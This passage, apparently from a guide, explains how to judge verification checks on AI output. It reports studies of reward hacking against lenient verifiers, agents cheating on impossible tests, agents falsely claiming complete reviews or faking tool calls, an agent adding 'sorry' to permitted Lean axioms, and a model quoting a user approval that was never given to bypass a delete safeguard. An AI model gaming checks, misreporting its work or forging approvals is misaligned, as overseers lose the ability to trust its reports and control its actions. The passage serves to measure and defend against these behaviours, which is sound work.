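The clearest experiment on training against a check is the one mentioned earlier from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), in which models listed examples instead of finding a general rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to write a logical rule that fits the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

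The original check tests only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so an answer that lists each train's direction ("train0 goes east" and so on) also passes.

Helff and colleagues exposed such lists by changing train0 to t1 and car0 to c1, keeping the colours and other properties, and applying the model's answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works there, but a list fails because train0 no longer exists. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the check on the original puzzle but failed on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

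They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all the models, about 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and about 460 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The table gives results for the hardest 250 puzzles. The last two columns follow from Helff and colleagues' figures.

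| | Found a real rule | Passed the original check | Share of passing answers with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 30% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 77% | 4% |

Ranking these models by the original check would have put them in almost reverse order, with the tiny GPT-5 Nano well ahead of GPT-5. With more effort, GPT-5 Mini became much better at finding rules, but a pass became weaker evidence that it had found one.

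Some shortcuts were also hard to spot by eye. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions named particular cars, so it was effectively a list of those cars.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the models trained without it, such as GPT-4o, took none. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models trained with RLVR, Olmo-3 7B and 32B, took no shortcuts either. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts.

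Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with the same settings except for the check. One copy got its reward from the original check. For about the first 250 steps, its scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The other copy got its reward from the renamed puzzles, and no gap appeared.

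All of this comes from one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues say they don't know how far it extends to other reasoning. The puzzles are also unusual because a model that learns one simple trick, listing the trains, can pass every one of them. Most sets of software tests have no single weakness that a model could exploit to pass them all.

### Whether training tolerates an imperfect check

Every check that developers use in training makes some errors, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much this matters.

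Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. They corrupted the test results for a random share of the groups of answers, turning every pass into a fail and every fail into a pass. With up to 20% of groups corrupted, the model scored within one point of a model trained on correct results. It scored about two points lower at 30% and much lower at 40%. These estimates are rough, and the data at 20% are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

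The formula for advantage explains why this much corruption does little harm. Swapping all the passes and fails in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At 20% corruption that is 0.6A, so training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. At 50% the average advantage is zero, so training gets no useful signal.

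*Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes a similar argument for checks whose false passes and false alarms occur at different rates. It defines J as the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If J is positive, the check's errors mostly slow learning down, but if J is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may make the model worse. The LLM judge that passed about a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 has a J of about 0.5, so on this theory it could still be used for training, though learning would be slow.

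These results assume that the errors fall at random, so the model can do nothing to bring them about. Plesner and colleagues say plainly that their experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, do. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built particular errors into the check:

- Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on where it ended.
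- Consistent false alarms also caused only a delay. When the check rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic.
- Consistent false passes did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* gives the figures: a model that got 85.6% of sums right after training with a correct check got 64.3% right when the check passed any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% right when it passed any answer containing "python".

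The two words had such different effects because the model could open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to get "python" into its answers, it wrote what looked like a computer program followed by an invented result. Rewarding "python" therefore also rewarded the model for not doing the arithmetic.

The false-pass rate at the start of training did not predict how much the check would harm the model. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the check accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model improved for a while and then stalled. When they allowed errors in only one direction, the check accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained model was worse. They suggest the one-sided check taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

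Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, and naturally occurring ones can be harder to exploit. Zhang trained small models on Python problems with the usual tests, about three per problem, which let some wrong programs through. For comparison, Zhang also trained the same models with about 100 other tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the score during training by 8.37 points, and about half of the programs behind the suspected false passes were wrong. Yet on new problems the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.20 points, and false passes did not become more common over 400 training steps. This is probably because each weak set of tests let through different bugs, so the model had no general trick to learn. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find one.

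*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured exactly how training against a lenient check affected a model's explanations. Programs allowed or blocked an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model had to say which features explained a decision. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, the researchers could compute the right explanation for every case. The lenient check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The lenient check scored the trained model at 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact check raised the true score to 0.871.

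Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each check before training by giving it pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. They combined this rate with the check's average tendency to score too high or too low and the results of a short trial run. Together these predicted what kind of failure training would produce, but not how bad it would be. This is more hopeful than Egashira and colleagues' result, probably because the test pairs included padded explanations. The model later learned to pad its explanations, and an audit without padded examples would not have measured how the check responded to that trick.

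*Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends mostly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. This explains most of the disagreement between studies. Those that found little harm involved errors the model could not control, while those that found serious harm involved errors it could. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Even random errors may do more harm to other models. In one of the 58 studies, a Qwen model lost about four points when 40% of the rewards were reversed, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

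Someone judging an answer can work with a check that makes random errors at a known rate, because the arithmetic for passing answers still holds. A check is more worrying if developers also used it, or a similar one such as tests in the same style, to train the model. Users can seldom find out what a company trained on, so it is safer to assume that a model has had plenty of practice at passing common kinds of check, such as public benchmarks and short sets of software tests.

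### Hidden tests, a second check and plausibility limits

The simplest remedy is to withhold some tests from both the model and the search. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the benchmark that Sakana had used. One task asks for a fast version of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test inputs were all between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test by the shape of its input and returned the input unchanged, which passed with a reported speedup of 374 times. The hidden tests multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the kernel fails on the negative numbers.

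The hidden tests, which caught wrong programs, affected 11.6% of problems. The same study also compared the kernels with a properly configured version of PyTorch. This fairer speed comparison made a bigger difference overall. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average result fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The three kinds of altered input are now public, so a later model could learn to handle only those.

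Anyone who uses a coding assistant can apply the same idea by keeping a few tests hidden from it. Before the work starts, the user writes down a few inputs, including awkward ones such as an empty order or a parcel over the weight limit, and the result each should give. The user runs these tests once, when the assistant reports that it has finished. If the program fails and the assistant sees why, those tests are no longer hidden, so the next version needs new ones.

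A second check that plays no part in choosing the answer is stronger still, provided its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If each check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and 10% of attempts are right, then 69% of the answers that pass the first check are right, and 98% of those that pass both. If 1% of attempts are right, the second check raises the share from 17% to 80%. Blindly retrying until an answer passes both checks would not change these figures, but showing the model why it failed the second check would, because the model could then learn what that check misses too.

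Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training needs such an outside source. A check can give identical verdicts in two cases, one where every answer it passes is right and another where some are wrong. The training records will then contain the same answers, scores and changes to the model, so no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart. Someone has to test some of the passing answers by other means. Moya and colleagues used audits of this kind to correct the training of a language model whose rewards had been rising while its accuracy fell, and the accuracy recovered.

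The audits may have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty check with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct check on every tenth step was enough to keep one model from stalling, but the model that learned to write "python" needed it on every second step.

The last remedy is to calculate the best possible result before looking at the reported one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip. The job takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that reports a shorter time has not done the work. The calculation takes a few minutes and does not require knowing which trick the model used. This is useful because the Stanford group found that new exploits keep replacing the ones developers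 patch.

The same reasoning works for other claims. If a model outputs an estimate that its new delivery routes will save a company £3 million a year, but the company spends only £2 million a year on deliveries, anyone can tell that something is wrong without inspecting the routes.

A plausibility limit catches only implausibly good results, and many false passes are more modest. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, still rejected 14.5% of the submissions from AI agents for gaming the evaluation. The most common trick was to do the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back at the end. This makes a kernel somewhat faster without exceeding any physical limit, so catching it requires a test of the kernel's precision.

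## Measure how often the check passes wrong outputs

The value of a pass depends on the check's false-pass rate, but few checks come with a measured rate. The fourth step in judging a check is therefore to run it on outputs you already know are right or wrong and count the wrong ones that pass.

### Planted errors and controls

Suppose a firm has one AI model summarise contracts and a second model check the summaries. To test the second model, the firm could take 60 summaries that a lawyer has confirmed and plant an error in 30 of them, such as a wrong renewal date or a missing exception. It would then shuffle all 60 and run the check as usual. Telling the checking model to expect planted errors would probably make it flag summaries more readily than it does in normal use.

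The 30 untouched summaries are controls that should pass. A check that rejects 28 of the 30 altered summaries but also 27 of the 30 correct ones barely distinguishes between the two groups.

Software engineers automate this with mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change (a mutation), such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. If no test fails on a copy, its mutation has "survived", and the engineers have found an error that their tests can't detect. For example, if all forty tests of a delivery-charge program use light parcels, none will fail when the surcharge for parcels over 30 kg is changed from £8 to £80. The engineers then know to add a test with a parcel over 30 kg.

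Some planted changes that pass the check are harmless. If the program records weights in whole kilograms, changing "more than 30" to "at least 31" makes no difference, so no test could catch it. Someone has to confirm that each planted change is an error.

Overall agreement with the right answers can improve while a check misses more of the cases that matter. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) had language models rate the severity of depression in Reddit posts. In one set of 706 posts, human annotators had labelled 50 severe. When a small model reasoned about the symptoms and chose the label itself, it missed 10 of the 50. When the model only marked symptoms and a fixed rule counted them, agreement with the human labels rose from 0.112 to 0.255, on a scale where 0 is chance, but the method missed 47 of the 50. Severe posts were so rare that hardly ever using that label improved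 the score.

### How many errors to plant

Even if the check catches all 30 planted errors, its false-pass rate could be well above zero. A check that passes 10% of wrong outputs would catch all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. One that passes 5% would catch them all about 21% of the time.

By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. For n planted errors and no false passes, the highest rate r that survives is the solution of

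(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. The table gives this limit, along with the limits when a few errors pass.

| Errors planted | None pass | One passes | Three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Whether 30 is enough depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the check passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, an answer that passes has a 96% chance of being right. If the model is right only 10% of the time, that chance drops to 51%, and raising it to 91% requires a false-pass rate of 1%. So a check on a model that is seldom right needs to be tested on many more wrong outputs.

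Published measurements can rest on very few errors. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems and hid some of the tests for each. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote seven programs that passed the visible tests without properly solving the problem. The hidden tests caught four and missed three, because one problem's tests were badly chosen and its hidden tests came from the same set. Three misses out of seven are compatible with a false-pass rate from about 10% to 82%.

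The arithmetic also assumes that the planted errors are a random sample of the errors that matter. A check that catches 300 wrong dates is good at catching wrong dates, but it may still miss other kinds of errors.

### Tests that only a wrong program can pass

Researchers can also set a task on which every pass is a false pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) adapted mutation testing by altering the tests instead of the program. They started with two collections of programming problems, LiveCodeBench's short self-contained puzzles and SWE-bench's repairs to large real software projects.

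Zhong and colleagues changed one expected result in the one-off version of each problem. If the specification calls for a function that turns 2 into 4, the altered test expects 5. In the conflicting version, they kept the test that expects 4 and added one that expects 5. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test contradicted the specification. A program that follows the specification fails these tests, so a pass means the model departed from the specification or tampered with the tests.

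Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran them on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, both of which should fail them. At least one of the two passed in 8.8% of the one-off cases and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and the researchers discarded those cases.

On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. On the short puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave the required results only in the tested situations.

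These are rates of cheating on tasks that can only be passed by cheating, so they don't show how often the check passes an ordinary mistake. They also depend heavily on the set-up. The table shows how two changes to the set-up affect the rates on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Problems | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
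| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Even the loosest instructions told the models not to modify the tests. The strict ones also told them to stop and explain when they found a faulty test. Letting the model hand over the task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models.

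Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary problems. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of their honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though not from cheating in other ways. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only. Someone measuring a check should give the model the same instructions, permissions and number of attempts as in real use, because a rate measured under stricter conditions will be too low.

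Working in a team can also change the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

### Current cheating rates

The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks that they can complete honestly and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent,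 asked to free up space, deleted a file that another team was using. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
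| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-5's 76% comes from tasks with no honest way to pass, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% does not show that OpenAI has almost eliminated cheating. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two OpenAI models may well be. Other things being equal, a pass is better evidence of a correct output when it comes from a model near the top. But a model that never cheats can still make honest mistakes, and these figures do not measure how many of those a check would catch.

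It can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated on an ordinary task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks. Software can detect when an agent uses one, so cheating can be counted without a person or an LLM judge.

### Errors like the model's own

Zhong and colleagues used the programs that passed ImpossibleBench, all known to be wrong, to test LLM judges that look for cheating. On the short puzzles, the judges caught 86–89% of the cheats. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Testing only on short puzzles would have put the miss rate at about one in eight, but on realistic software it was 35–58%.

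One of the missed cheats shows why. The task was to make a database tool use a new name for a setting in place of an outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and explained that this kept the tool compatible with older software. The judge accepted the explanation. Because a model's own mistakes often come with such arguments, they may be much harder for a check to catch than a planted error that comes with none, such as a wrong date typed into a correct summary.

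The best test material is the model's own wrong answers. To collect them, you can give the model typical questions whose answers you know, then run the check on its wrong answers. Mistakes that colleagues caught in past work are easier to collect, but they make the check look better than it is because they leave out the mistakes nobody caught. Hand-made errors are worth adding to cover rare but serious mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose.

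Reviewing only the outputs that a check flags has the same weakness. NIST, the US standards agency, had people verify each case of cheating that its AI review tool flagged in old test records. This removed false alarms but could not reveal the cases the tool had missed, as NIST acknowledges. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also ran its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. The institute still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

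### The cost of false alarms

When a check rejects too many correct outputs, people soon stop reading its alarms, especially if real errors are rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Suppose a check catches 90% of such sessions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At that rate, 1,000 sessions would produce 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. An engineer who investigates a few dozen alarms and finds mostly honest work will start closing the rest unread, including the true ones.

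A stricter threshold for raising an alarm might catch only 70% of the bad sessions but wrongly flag 1% of the good ones. That gives 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones. This check flags fewer bad sessions, but it would probably stop more errors because people would keep reading the alarms.

False alarms can also cause false passes, because when a check rejects right answers, cheating may be the only way left to pass. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, the tests for nine problems rejected valid answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. For one input, its test accepted only 20250126 and 1, although any positive whole number could have replaced 20250126. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote expected answers straight into its program on four of the nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but Claude Code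 and Google's Gemini CLI showed the same pattern. Running a few different correct solutions through the tests beforehand could have exposed the fault.

### An LLM judge measured against experts

Some work has no answer key, only expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question.

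At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

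The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points. The other frontier models were close to chance.

Fable 5's preference for a proposal is a weak check, since it raises the chance that an expert would also prefer that proposal from 50% to only 60%. The second figure may be lower in everyday use, because the 92 pairs leave out the close calls.

Measuring the judges also revealed faults that users can address. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Users can run an LLM judge in both orders and ignore verdicts that flip. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing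 the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

### When nobody knows the answers

This measurement needs cases with known answers, which are missing where checks matter most, such as when people ask a model for a new drug target or a solution to an unsolved design problem. Easier cases may not be a good guide to these, as the judges' results on SWE-bench suggest. This is a practical form of the experimenter's regress, and no method removes it entirely.

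A partial remedy is to have an expert re-check a random sample of real outputs, without seeing the check's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the check rejected. Suppose a check has passed 800 of 1,000 outputs, and an expert examines 50 passes and 50 rejections:

- Five of the 50 passes are wrong. That is 10%, which suggests about 80 wrong outputs among the 800 passes.
- Thirty of the 50 rejections are wrong. That is 60%, which suggests about 120 wrong outputs among the 200 rejections.

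About 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, and the check passed about 80 of them, a false-pass rate of 40%. It also rejected about 80 of the 800 right outputs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Because 90% of the outputs it passed were right, looking only at those would have made the check seem much better than it is. All these figures are rough because the samples were small.

Expert re-checking works only if experts can recognise a right answer. In the TASTE study, the researchers could hardly agree at first, so a single expert's verdict would have been a poor standard. Having two experts mark the same outputs separately shows whether they agree, and letting them discuss their disagreements may reduce them.

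Some outputs can be scored later, once the correct answer is known. A retailer can record which sales forecasts a check passed and which it rejected, then compare both groups with actual sales at the end of the quarter. The retailer has to keep the rejected forecasts to find out how many were right. This method is slow, and if the retailer switches to a new forecasting model in the meantime, the measured rate describes how the check handled the old model's mistakes.

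## Confirm that the check was run and that failures changed the output

A false-pass rate is only meaningful if someone runs the check. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass without having run them, it doesn't matter how good the tests are. So the fifth step is to confirm that the check ran, that nobody altered it, and that a failing verdict changed the output.

### Statements and records

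A test runner, the program that executes the tests, prints a line such as "40 tests passed" as a record of what happened. A language model can write the same line without running anything, because reports on finished code usually contain one. The line is then only a statement, like ChatGPT's assurance that the Varghese case existed. A chat window may display both lines in the same way.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic measured how often its models invent results for actions they can't take. It wrote 500 prompts that asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but gave it no tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result on 87% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 95%. Anthropic had picked prompts that an older model failed, so the problem is probably rarer in ordinary use.

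Agents that have tools may still do only part of a task and report having done all of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers used each agent's action log to identify the files it had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared in the log. An LLM judge then compared the list with the agent's final report.

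| | Runs that left a file unread | Of those, claimed a full review | Of those, didn't mention the gap | Of those, admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In total, 409 runs falsely claimed a full review, and only 366 runs had read something from every file. Even if all 366 claimed a full review, fewer than half of such claims were true. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

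These rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made long and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They are a good reason for caution about large reviews but provide little evidence about a request to fix one function.

Delegation doesn't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents (agents that work for the main one), the agents covered more files. But they didn't disclose the gap in 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model. The main agent may just be passing on what a subagent told it.

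Newer models seem to report failures more honestly. Anthropic gave its models records of coding sessions that contained failing tests or missing features and asked them to summarize the sessions. Earlier Claude models hid the failures more than half the time, while Mythos 5 did so much less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Both findings come from Anthropic's own tests, and the company calls the summary test a relatively simple "toy" evaluation.

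Asking an agent directly which tests it ran and which failed is still useful. In another of Anthropic's tests, the answers to problems sometimes leaked into files that the model could see. Mythos 5 failed to report about a quarter of the leaks it saw, even when instructed to report them, but Claude models disclosed the leak in the vast majority of cases when asked in a follow-up message.

An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built or improved other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

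### What a genuine record can leave out

A real test log may come from a different version of the program than the one delivered. In four of the contradicted reports in *AgentSWE*, a model claimed that new code worked or had passed verification, although the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required results on both practice cases, but it had never run the file it delivered. A last-minute edit is enough to cause this, so a log is useful only if it identifies the exact version tested.

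A real, current log can also fail to show that the agent did what the user asked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update a particular proposal to change the software, but the agent had put the changes somewhere else. The study found 235 claims that overstated success, 69% of the unfaithful claims it identified. In 56 cases, the agent treated an intermediate step or a restricted check as proof that the whole thing worked. In one of these, the agent tested a rebuilt plug-in for 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real service.

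Agents can forge records too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. A record is therefore much stronger evidence if the agent cannot write to it.

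Even that kind of record has to be read alongside the agent's report. In a small experiment, *Truthgate* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model programming tasks with contradictory tests, while the host computer logged every file change and re-ran the original tests. In one set of 12 runs, the model appeared from the log alone to have falsely claimed success nine times. But in all nine runs the model had edited the contradictory test and told the user so, a disclosure that appeared only in its report.

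### The agent that changed the permitted axioms

If someone weakens a check before it runs, it can still produce a genuine record of a pass. This nearly happened during work on MIP\* = RE, a theorem about how much a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated a central part of the theorem's proof into Lean. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines in 63 days. People set the goals, resolved discrepancies between the code and the published paper, and audited the final theorem.

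The project had an automatic audit that used Lean to list the axioms each important theorem relied on, then compared them with a permitted list. On 20 May 2026, one theorem relied on a smaller result whose proof was still missing. Lean treats "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so the audit failed. An agent assigned to repair the failure added "sorry" to the permitted lists for two theorems to make the check pass.

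An audit found the change fourteen minutes later. The next repair restored both lists and supplied the missing proof. The work was merged into the project's main version that day, with the strict check back in place. Lu and colleagues say this is the project's only recorded case of an agent loosening the lists.

Several arrangements made the catch possible:

- The axiom check blocked any change that failed it. The agent was working on a separate copy of the project, called a branch, so the loosened lists never affected the main version.
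- The permitted axioms were written out in a file, and the project's history stored every edit with its time and contents. The tampering therefore appeared as a visible change to two lists, which was easy to find and reverse.
- Automated reviewers compared proposed changes with the published paper. They took their instructions from the protected main version, so an agent could not soften the review of its own work by editing those instructions on its branch.

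The permitted lists lacked this last protection. The agent could edit them on the same branch that was being checked. If the check had read them from the main version, the edit would have had no effect on it. The project relied on someone noticing the edit, and in this case someone did.

A separate program also compares the finished theorem with an independently stored statement of it, and Tao's Palomar registry has since rechecked the proof from its registered source.

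Protecting the check doesn't help if the agent supplies the evidence the check examines. Anthropic's September system card describes a destructive operation that needed the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 got past this requirement by quoting an approval the user never wrote, which began "Bypass limit for deletes please". Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but an approval step is still much safer if the user's answer goes straight to the check instead of through the agent.

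### Whether a failure changed anything

Some checks report a problem but don't stop the work. In April 2026, an agent on the MIP\* = RE project had to formalise a result that produces certain mathematical objects close to a given measurement. Its version could be satisfied by a trivial object unrelated to the measurement. An automated reviewer flagged this risk in the proposed change but had no power to block it, and the change went into the main version. The statement was repaired that night only because someone followed up, filing a report 19 minutes after the change went in.

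From mid-May the project ran further blocking checks, which looked for hidden assumptions and for theorems that the project's notes marked as unfaithful to the paper. By mid-July these checks had run 4,113 times on proposed changes and failed 49 times. Lu and colleagues traced 42 of the failures to timeouts and similar technical faults. The other seven flagged problems in the work. On the branches that Lu and colleagues inspected, agents repaired the flagged items before the changes were merged.

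Rerunning a check is sensible after a timeout but not after a real failure, especially if the output varies from run to run and may pass by luck. A log that contains only "failed" followed by "passed" doesn't distinguish a timeout from a real failure, so a reader needs to see what changed in between.

A falling number of failures can mislead too. One of the project's checks searched for names that agents tended to give to unproved assumptions, such as "Bridge" and "Package". When Lu and colleagues applied it to old versions of the code, it flagged 63 items on 6 May and none by the end of 11 May, the day the check came into use. Much of the drop came from real repairs, but renaming the items would have lowered the count just as much. The number of "sorry" placeholders, which mark acknowledged gaps in the proof, rose from one to ten in May because reviewers had restored theorems that agents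 had quietly made easier. This rise was an improvement, because many gaps had previously been hidden.

### What AI research systems disclose

The MIP\* = RE project is unusual in publishing enough for outsiders to reconstruct all this. Ding and colleagues examined what was publicly available for 24 AI research systems that could be run:

| Disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
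| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or step-by-step logs | 9 of 24 (38%) |

Released code lets an outsider rerun a system, but a new run doesn't show what happened in the original one. If the results differ, nobody can tell whether the original result came from luck, a mistake or selective reporting. Seeds and logs would help settle that, but most systems come without them. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still works, so the 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems an outsider could rerun.

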